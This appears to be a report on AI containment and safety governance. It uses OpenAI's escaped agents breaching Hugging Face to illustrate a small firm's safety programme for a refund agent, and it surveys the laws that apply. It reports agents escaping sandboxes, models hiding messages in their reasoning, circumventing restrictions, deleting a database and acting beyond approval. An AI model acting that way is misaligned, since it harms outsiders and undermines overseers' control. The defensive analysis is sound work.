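| Blocking safeguards | Judge requests and actions, and stop dangerous ones | Fewer successful attempts |
| Monitoring and response | Detects unusual behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene | Less damage |

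The company relies on different layers as a model moves from research to employees and then to the public:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work outside those environments | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
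| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for the stricter controls during research. The model hasn't completed the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes use it on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person examines individually.

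OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning, a training method, nevertheless called alignment the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express. This is consistent with the November account if "first" means earliest. Training that stops rewarding a model for cheating can prevent an attempt, but the company still needs a sandbox in case the training doesn't work.

Before letting employees use a model outside the isolated environments, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction, and others replay recorded Codex sessions to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI calls this wider access a large change in risk because the model can then affect the systems the company runs on. By default, OpenAI expects employees who use Codex to use an automatic reviewer that refers potentially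 dangerous actions back to them.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests, and outside organisations test its most capable models. Staff also review alerts from internal use. Once a model is public, AI agents and people look for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself, sometimes by connecting evidence from several accounts.

Reliance on alignment grows partly because the model is given more access. A model can't help an employee with internal code unless it can reach that code, and the sandbox can't then protect the code from every bad change. In the safety review between stages, the company judges whether it has good enough evidence that alignment is strong enough. The shift itself doesn't prove this. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The company also plans to use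 adversarial testing as evidence in safety cases.

The four layers aren't fully independent. Monitoring works better if a model writes down its real reasoning, because a stated intention to cheat is easier to catch. According to Financial Express, Suleyman described an incident in which OpenAI found that models had altered their written reasoning to leave messages for future versions of themselves. Such misbehaviour weakens both alignment and monitoring.

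OpenAI has two partial answers to this problem. Its September guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the monitoring also starts with the model's internal activity, where detectors look for suspicious patterns. Other models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the complete record. The detectors don't depend on the model writing honestly, though they can also miss things.

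The office firm receives a model only at the last stage, after the developer has come to rely heavily on alignment. The rented model doesn't come with the developer's research sandbox, so if the firm wants strong containment, it has to supply most of it.

### Two readings of the July breach

People have explained OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face both as a failure of containment and as a failure of alignment. The facts support parts of each explanation.

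On the containment reading, the agents got out because a package service had flaws and the environment had no second barrier to stop them. OpenAI could fix this with better engineering. According to scenarica, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler makes a general argument for this approach, which is that nobody yet knows well how to align the most capable systems, while experts largely agree on ways to control them.

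However, closing the known gaps had already failed once, when the agents escaped through a second flaw in the repaired service. As long as a model keeps looking for a way out, each repair protects the company only until the model finds another gap.

If the incident is read as an alignment failure, the gap mattered only because the agents chose to use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that they moved beyond their intended boundaries despite existing controls. A model that respected those boundaries would have reported the gap or left it alone.

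This reading also has a weakness, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, so their behaviour wasn't a fair sample of how they act for customers. But a model assigned to hack one target doesn't have permission to attack somebody else.

Anthropic's incidents allow a rough comparison of the readings, because all four test environments had open internet access. One model identified its target as a real company and carried on, while another stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Neither had a working network boundary, so the outcome depended on the model's behaviour. The tasks differed, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. A working network block would probably have prevented both incidents whatever the models did.

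Both readings can be right, because in the harm model, reducing either the number of attempts or the chance of success to zero would have prevented the breach. A company can usually repair a known gap faster than it can change a model's tendencies, so containment should come first in an emergency, though this doesn't make it the better long-term investment.

In response, OpenAI worked on both containment and alignment. Besides rebuilding its research environments, it began applying its main alignment techniques to more stages of training for its most capable models. It is making the systems that score a model's behaviour better at detecting unsafe actions, training models to be more honest about what they have done, and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in tests and oversight.

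The blogger thezvi discusses a related case in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. OpenAI took an internal model offline to add safeguards after the model had circumvented restrictions. thezvi praises the decision and accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but rejects catching repeated escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution. On this view, studying each incident to find the underlying problem can work, but patching one symptom after another leaves the danger in place. A good test of a company's response to an escape is whether the company can name the gap it closed and explain what it did about the model's reason for using that gap.

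In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California offers a third reading, that the company's management was at fault. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI's later pauses in training count against the claim that it always puts speed first. But neither technical reading explains why staff let the tests continue despite the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the tests when those warnings appeared, even with the same sandbox and model.

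## What a company's AI safety programme should include

A safety programme sets clear rules in advance about who must act on early warnings. It names the people who decide, the evidence they need and the documents they must write so that others can check their decisions. Such a rule might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before the July breach.

For a deployer, the work can follow this order:

| Step | Who is responsible | Written product |
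|---|---|---|
| 1. Name who may approve and who may stop a system | Managing director | One-page mandate |
| 2. List every AI system | IT manager | Register |
| 3. Set each system's risk level | The system's owner | Risk assessment |
| 4. Choose a model and supplier | Owner and IT manager | Comparison, with reasons |
| 5. Set containment limits | IT manager | List of limits |
| 6. Test before release | Somebody who didn't build the system | Test report and signed decision |
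| 7. Monitor the system and rehearse a stop | Owner | Stop conditions and drill results |
| 8. Train staff and receive their reports | Personnel manager | Training record and reporting policy |
| 9. Review the system after changes | Owner | Dated entry in the register |

Suppose the office firm has 60 employees, sells kitchen equipment online and receives about 40 complaints a day. It wants its agent to read each complaint, decide whether to give a refund and, if so, pay it. Five or six people can share the nine steps, and all the documents should fit in a dozen pages.

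### Authority to approve and to stop

Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology services company Avanade, has a rule that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He told IT Brew that people in his position often find nobody can say who that person is. This is one executive's impression, but a firm can quickly check for the problem by asking who the contact is for each system it runs.

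The office firm's managing director names the customer service manager as the refund agent's owner, which makes her responsible for its results. The finance director approves its release, because the service manager has the most to gain from the time it saves and might overlook a weakness. Any employee on shift may stop the agent, but only the finance director may restart it. Stopping should take less authority than starting, since an unnecessary stop usually causes nothing worse than some late replies. Each role has a deputy in case somebody is on holiday.

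### An inventory that includes unapproved systems

A firm can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at Gartner, recommends security tools that can find every agent in a company's environment at any time. A small firm can find many of them without special tools by looking for AI subscriptions in expense claims, checking which outside programs can access staff mailboxes, and asking people what they use. It will probably get more honest answers if it promises not to punish anyone who declares a system by a set date.

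Suppose the search finds eleven systems and the IT manager had approved four of them. One of the unapproved systems is an agent that a salesman runs on his laptop, with access to his whole mailbox. The IT manager enters all eleven in a register, then finds an owner for each or switches it off. The refund agent's entry lists its owner, exact model version, tools, credentials, data, risk level, last review and how to stop it.

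In *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies' security chiefs, Clinton (2026) warns that checking the register quarterly is too slow for systems that change more often than that. Clinton suggests automating the checks, possibly with an agent. A firm that uses an agent for this should make sure the agent can't edit its own entry.

### Refusals and narrow pilots

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that if a company refuses requests for agents, staff will adopt them anyway. The company then has no records of what those agents do and usually no way to switch them off. Clinton thinks most unsanctioned use starts because the approved route is slow. Approving agents without controls is no better, because the first serious incident will set back the company's whole AI effort.

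The argument for narrow pilots is that a firm should risk the least at the start, when it knows little about how an agent will behave. Andrew Tannenbaum, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, advises companies to begin with lower-risk uses, watch how the controls work, and add human oversight as the risks grow. The six government agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks fits this view.

By default, Anthropic gives a small group access to an agent, monitors the records and then widens access. Managing employees outside the pilot is harder. If the pilot lasts nine months, a salesman with a laptop will start using an agent without waiting for access.

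Clinton has a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells agents and the guide follows each control it recommends with an account of how Claude Cowork provides it. The guide gives no figures on how often a refusal leads to unsanctioned use. The argument is plausible, but it supports quick decisions better than broad access. The office firm could promise to answer every request within ten working days and offer staff an approved low-risk tool in the meantime.

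### Setting the risk level

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed agent. For the refund agent, before the firm sets any limits, the answers are:

| Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | Every complaint, including attachments |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Read orders, write to customers and pay refunds, under its own account |
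| What is the blast radius if it is misaligned? | The whole balance of the payment account |
| What can the company observe? | Every tool call, in a log that separates the agent's actions from employees' |

Clinton estimates the blast radius by multiplying scope by severity. Scope can range from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly to a true incident. The company then grants the narrowest capability that will do the job. Clinton also advises defining untrusted content once, in writing. For the office firm, the definition should include delivery notes that customers wrote and anything employees paste in from outside.

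According to Clinton, an agent that takes in no untrusted content carries almost no agent-specific risk, so the company should approve it quickly. That goes too far. Replit's agent deleted a live database without any hostile text to prompt it. The questions also don't ask directly whether the company can undo an action, or whether the harm falls on outsiders. A firm can add both and sort its systems into three levels:

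| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public information, or files the user supplies | Customer records one at a time, or payments under a fixed total | Personal data in bulk, live systems, or payments with no fixed total |
| Autonomy | A person uses or discards every result | Acts alone within fixed limits | Acts alone with wide discretion |
| Reversibility | The user can undo a mistake | The firm can't always undo a mistake but can afford it | The firm can't undo a mistake and would struggle to afford it |
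| Effect on outsiders | None until a person passes the result on | Minor harm to one customer at a time | Serious harm to somebody, or harm to many people |
| Example | Summarising a meeting | Small refunds under a daily total | Running the payroll |
| Minimum limits | Approved supplier; no access beyond the user's chosen files | Separate identity; fixed tools or a sandbox; allowlists; a policy engine with caps | As for medium, plus a second independent barrier and a person's approval for each action the firm can't undo |
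| Minimum tests | Trial by the owner | A scripted attempt to break each limit | As for medium, plus an attack by a strong model or outside testers |
| Minimum monitoring | Yearly check of the register entry | Log outside the agent's reach; alerts whenever it works; a stop drill every six months | As for medium, plus somebody on call or an automatic stop at all hours; a drill every quarter |
| Who approves | Department manager | Finance director | Managing director, after advice from somebody outside the project |

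The highest answer in the first four rows sets the level. An average would be misleading, because an agent that spends nearly all its time summarising meetings but can also delete the customer database would be rated medium.

The refund agent is high-risk with an unrestricted payment key. Capping each refund and the daily total lowers the risk to medium. The firm should count a limit only if software outside the model enforces it and somebody has tested it, so the agent stays high-risk until the tests are done.

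### Choosing a model and supplier

Published evidence can help a firm shortlist model suppliers. The firm should look for results of prompt injection tests on the exact model it would rent, and for candid accounts of past incidents. It should also ask how much notice each supplier gives before changing or withdrawing a model.

Clinton recommends asking suppliers to demonstrate seven controls in the customer's own systems:

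- an identity for the agent that the customer can issue and revoke
- an allowlist of connected services
- separate permission for each kind of action
- a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials
- an allowlist for outgoing traffic
- a live feed of the agent's actions
- a switch that stops connectors for everyone

Demonstrating that a control works is more useful than recording that it exists. For example, according to the guide, Claude Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs in July 2026, so customers had to rely on the live feed.

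Suppose the office firm tries two models on 200 old complaints. Model A decides 188 correctly and Model B 192. The firm then adds hostile instructions to 50 of the complaints. Model A follows the instructions in one complaint and Model B in six. The firm chooses Model A, because four more correct decisions in 200 don't justify giving strangers a much better chance of steering payments. The IT manager records the figures and the reason for the choice, so that whoever reviews it next year can compare against them.

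### Limits and tests for the refund agent

Clinton warns that responsibility becomes unclear when an agent carries an employee's identity into systems the employee isn't watching. The IT manager therefore gives the refund agent its own account, with these limits:

- It reads only the order that the complaint concerns, and replies only to the address on file.
- It refunds up to £50 without approval, and only to the card or account that paid for the order.
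- It drafts refunds from £50 to £500 for an employee to approve. Employees handle larger ones without it.
- Its own refunds can't exceed £1,000 a day. With 40 complaints a day and an average refund of £20, the firm would pay at most about £800 on a normal day.
- It works from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when somebody can respond to an alert.

An engineer who didn't build the system then attempts everything these limits forbid. A single failure postpones the release.

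The limits can't make the agent's decisions correct, so the firm also runs a two-week trial in which the agent proposes a decision on each of 400 complaints and employees make the real one. The agent gets 14 wrong, or 3.5%, which is above the 2% ceiling the finance director had set. Twelve of the errors are among the 160 complaints about damaged or faulty goods, and only 2 are among the 240 about late delivery, which can usually be decided from the order record.

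She approves the agent for late deliveries only. These come to about 24 complaints and £480 a day, so she lowers the daily limit to £600. Two errors in 240 is a rate of 0.8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Employees therefore keep checking a random sample of the agent's decisions, and they continue to handle complaints about faulty goods themselves until a later trial goes better.

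### Stop conditions and drills

Clinton compares an agent that has drifted from its user's intentions to an insider attack, and cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which companies took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A fault in the refund agent that lasted 67 days could cost nearly £29,000, at £600 per working day. The firm's accountant compares the agent's log with the payment company's list each morning before the agent starts, which should limit the loss from an obvious fault to one day's total.

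The service manager writes down when the employee on shift must stop the agent without asking anyone:

- a refund goes to an account that didn't pay for the order
- a reply contains another customer's details
- the agent pays more than ten refunds in ten minutes
- the log and the payment company's list don't match

If the agent has to stop twice in three months for the same reason, the firm withdraws it, because the repair has evidently failed.

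A stop can be partial. In Claude Cowork, for example, an administrator can switch off connectors for the whole company, remove one group's access, or block only the write actions of one connector. Clinton advises companies to plan for all of these options before an incident. If the employee on shift can't tell how far the problem extends, she should stop the whole agent.

The IT manager runs the first drill on a busy afternoon by adding fake refunds to a copy of the log that feeds the alerts. The target is 15 minutes from alert to stop, but it takes 48 because the employee on shift tries to phone the service manager, who is on a train. The employee doesn't need anyone's permission, so the firm prints that at the top of the stop instructions and repeats the drill a month later.

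### Training and a safe way to report problems

An hour of training is enough for most employees. They need to know what they may give the agent, how to recognise a stop condition and how to stop the agent, and they should practise stopping it. Those who approve refunds also need to see examples of convincing but wrong drafts.

People report problems only if they think it is safe to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An outsider can't tell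 from the public statements who is right.

A company can make disputes over disclosures less likely by writing down in advance what a worried employee may share, and with whom. If it wants to discipline an employee who has recently made a report, someone outside that employee's chain of command should review the decision first.

At the office firm, reports go to the personnel manager, who has no stake in the agent's success and replies within two working days. An employee who approved a wrong refund can report it without penalty, because otherwise the person most likely to have seen a problem would have a reason to keep quiet.

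### Harms that limits on access don't prevent

*Wrong output* can lose money for customers as well as the firm. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no payment alert goes off because no money leaves the firm. Employees who check a sample of the agent's decisions therefore need to include refusals. Customers also need an easy way to ask for a person.

*Bias* can appear even if every decision looks reasonable on its own. To test for it, the firm could rewrite 100 old complaints in two versions each, one in fluent English and one with a foreign speaker's mistakes. Suppose the agent decides 12 of the pairs differently, and in 10 of those it refuses only the version with mistakes. If chance alone determined which version it refused, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The firm should investigate before the agent makes more decisions.

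*Privacy* can suffer without a leak. If a customer complains that a kettle burned her hand, the agent may need to read about her injury, but the firm has no good reason to keep the details for years or use them in marketing. The firm should set a deletion date and find out what the supplier keeps. Monitoring adds to the problem because, as Clinton notes, Cowork's live feed includes the text of users' prompts by default. Clinton advises companies to settle any privacy concerns before they turn the feed on.

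*Misuse by staff* can stay within every limit. For example, an employee could invent late deliveries for a friend and collect £50 each time. The order record should reveal a false delivery date, unless the employee can edit that record too. Someone outside customer service should check whether the same employees or addresses appear repeatedly in claims.

*Overreliance* develops slowly. Employees who haven't decided a complaint themselves for a year may forget how, and may stop questioning the agent's drafts. After each drill, the office firm can handle complaints by hand for the rest of the day. This keeps employees in practice and shows whether the firm could manage without the agent for a week.

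### Fresh review after a change

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody gives it new access. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic staff respond to failures in the company's systems. It could read logs, write messages in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible employee arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to prepare a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live.

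Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, since a person still had to approve the change, and advises companies not to base limits on what they think today's model can do. But it also shows a gap in Anthropic's original assessment, which counted Slack messages as limited write access even though the agent could use another agent's permissions by sending a message. A risk assessment should therefore include what other agents would do at the agent's request.

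New kinds of task can also bring out failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. It wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment for long tasks and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

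The office firm reviews the refund agent after any change to its model, tools, permissions or instructions, and every six months regardless. When the supplier replaces the model, the engineer repeats the boundary tests and runs the new version on the 400 complaints from the trial. In its first week, the new version can refund no more than £300 a day in total. A change elsewhere in the firm can also trigger a review. For example, if the accounts department gets an agent that can alter customers' bank details, the IT manager has to check whether the refund agent can send it messages.

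### Capability thresholds for developers

A developer needs the same nine steps for the agents its own staff use. It also has to make decisions about models whose abilities nobody yet knows well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, its members usually test whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that could enable severe harm, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing safeguards one at a time makes it easier to find a weak one, while testing them together can reveal failures that appear only in combination.

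*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with *Critical* capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. The July breach involved an unreleased model, which is a good reason to have safeguards during development.

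OpenAI also separates advice from approval. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects the advice.

Capability thresholds are useful only if companies can measure reliably when a model is approaching them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI would base these levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that relied on perplexity alone could fail to notice that its model had passed a dangerous level, so OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests.

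### Commitments to pause

A threshold has little effect unless the developer will halt development or deployment when its safeguards fall short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. All twelve covered accountability, but only nine gave conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

METR counted Anthropic among the eight. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

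The best defence of changing a pause commitment so that it applies only when the company has a significant lead is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company adopted this condition, none would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. That is probably also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

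Some companies have slowed their AI development. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. It has also promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. OpenAI complains that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and it argues for common ones. Until those exist, whether a company keeps a promise to pause depends mainly on the people who made it.

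### Safety cases and secured training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as already common in aviation and nuclear power, and suggests that AI developers use them for both self-regulation and government regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a specific context, so a good case for training a model in a closed environment is not evidence that the model is safe on an employee's laptop.

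On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI published guidelines for such incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

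The documents have to deal with three subjects:

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Repair training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit tests, and track whether the model recognises when it is in a test |
| Containment | Put several barriers around the sandboxes and the systems that host them, attack these barriers with versions of the model in training, and keep records that nobody can alter |
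| Monitoring | Detect known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses, and pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |

Containment work can delay research for weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra and on hacking, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to environments that met the standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. Other developers should do the same, because a pause would otherwise also delay the research that might end it.

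*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, explains how OpenAI wants to review the safety case for a training run. Someone other than the author looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

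Giving each reviewer a veto makes the process more cautious than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one of them will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only half the time. Vetoes also cause more unnecessary stops. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, vetoes would block about 27% of them and a majority vote about 3%. In practice, the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may all miss the same flaw.

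A safety case can also go out of date suddenly. For example, a case might claim that models can't reach the internet during training, citing the network settings and a series of failed attacks as evidence. When the agent reached the chatbot on 20 September, that claim would no longer have held for any run behind the same network restrictions. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs at once when a new problem undermines a case. After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in the training, and the company should warn affected outsiders quickly and publish what it finds.

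Some safety claims are harder to check than whether a model has a network connection. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four that Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI, in work that OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt. The last claim supports the two before it, because if models can hide their reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use may mean only that nobody noticed the subversion.

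A small deployer can adopt the dissent report with little effort. Before the refund agent goes live, the finance director could ask a warehouse employee to spend an afternoon writing a one-page case against it. The employee might know that the courier marks some parcels as delivered when it leaves them at a depot, so the agent would refuse refunds to customers whose parcels arrived a week later. The tests would have missed this, because the employees who judged the trial relied on the same delivery records.

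## Standards, laws and outside checks

The office firm could run a good safety programme for a year and then drop it during a busy Christmas. Governments and standards bodies try to make such programmes last, but few of their rules require containment. Most require a company to manage risk and document how it does so, but let it decide whether it needs sandboxes, allowlists or a way to stop its agents.

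The table is current as of early December 2026. The American state laws define a *large frontier developer* as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Instrument | Who it binds | What it asks for | From | Enforcement | Does it require containment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | A process for finding and managing risks | 2023 | None | No, only risk management |
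| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose it or promise it in a contract | A management system for AI | 2023 | Loss of the certificate | No, only risk management |
| Six-agency guidance on agents | Nobody | Narrow access, isolation and a way to interrupt agents | May 2026 | None | It recommends containment but can't require it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of listed uses | Human oversight, cybersecurity, logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In part: people must be able to stop the system |
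| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, only risk management |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | A published safety framework and incident reports | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No, only risk management |
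| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Much the same as California | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, only risk management |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, only risk management |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026 | None | No, only risk management |

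None of the three state laws binds the office firm, because it trains no models. The EU's high-risk rules don't cover refunds either, though they would cover an agent that ranked job applicants in the EU. Data protection law probably matters more to the firm. It requires security that suits the risk to personal data, including the risk that an agent leaks a customer list.

### Voluntary standards

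The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, dividing the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommendation closest to containment is that organisations have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. A company could follow that recommendation without limiting what the system can access while it runs.

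NIST started work specifically on agents in early 2026. It asked companies how they secure agents, and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. Such identification and authorisation could eventually help with the confused deputy problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would direct NIST to maintain standards, with several layers of security, for organisations that use agents.

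ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it sets policies, assigns roles, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It can then pay an accredited body to certify that it meets the standard. An annex lists controls, but the company decides which ones apply and explains why it left out the rest. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore contain their agents very differently.

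Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it mainly gives critics something to cite if a company breaks it.

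### What the six agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on containing agents is the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, which came out on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Beyond least privilege, it makes these recommendations:

- **Access:** Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of approved agents. Refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and don't let agents change their own privileges.
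- **Isolation:** Put high-risk agents in separate domains, so that a failure in one doesn't spread. Don't let agents write to logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.
- **Shutdown:** Make it possible to interrupt an agent during a task. Set agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, cut their permissions automatically when they behave unexpectedly, and keep an earlier version to return to.

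The agencies also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that decides this for itself could classify a risky action as routine.

One of the agencies' weaker suggestions is to require several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so a fixed spending limit would usually be more reliable. The agencies also don't rank their recommendations, so a small firm has to work out where to start.

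In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a news report about a gym. Without its user's explicit approval, an AI assistant had booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it couldn't undo. A rule requiring approval for actions that affect outsiders might have prevented this, but the gym couldn't rely on a stranger's agent having been set up according to government advice. A booking system that enforced the gym's own limits would also have prevented it.

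The agencies expect AI agents to keep behaving unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. Until then, they advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The advice is not binding, but a firm that ignored it might struggle to explain why to an insurer or a court after an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to making part of containment a legal requirement. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might finish assessing the current applicant, then stop and mark the list as incomplete.

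Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a suitable level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to an AI agent that screens applications would be such an outsider. The article doesn't specify a method, so the provider could respond with a sandbox or an allowlist, but it could also try to rely on filters.

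Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use, which requires someone who knows how to stop it.

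Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies have more time to prepare, but in the meantime people who apply for jobs through AI recruitment systems go without the protection.

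Separate EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The security requirement is mainly meant to protect the weights from theft, not to contain the model.

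### How a company's own framework can bind it

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and then to follow it, but they don't specify which limits to put on a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects the framework must address from 2028. One is the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. None of the ten mentions sandboxes or network access.

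Containment can still become a legal duty if a company writes it into its safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under California law and a public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its list of security measures includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." California can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

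About six weeks after OpenAI published that sentence, its agents reached the internet from a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. Whether this broke the commitment is debatable, because the sentence appears under insider threats, in a section about protecting assets such as model weights, and "by default" allows exceptions. Still, the commitment shows how a general law about risk management can lead to a specific, enforceable promise about containment.

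Fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to two independent network barriers can be fined for having only one, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare them. The laws would be stronger if they set a few minimum requirements for high-risk work, such as a test of the network boundary before each evaluation.

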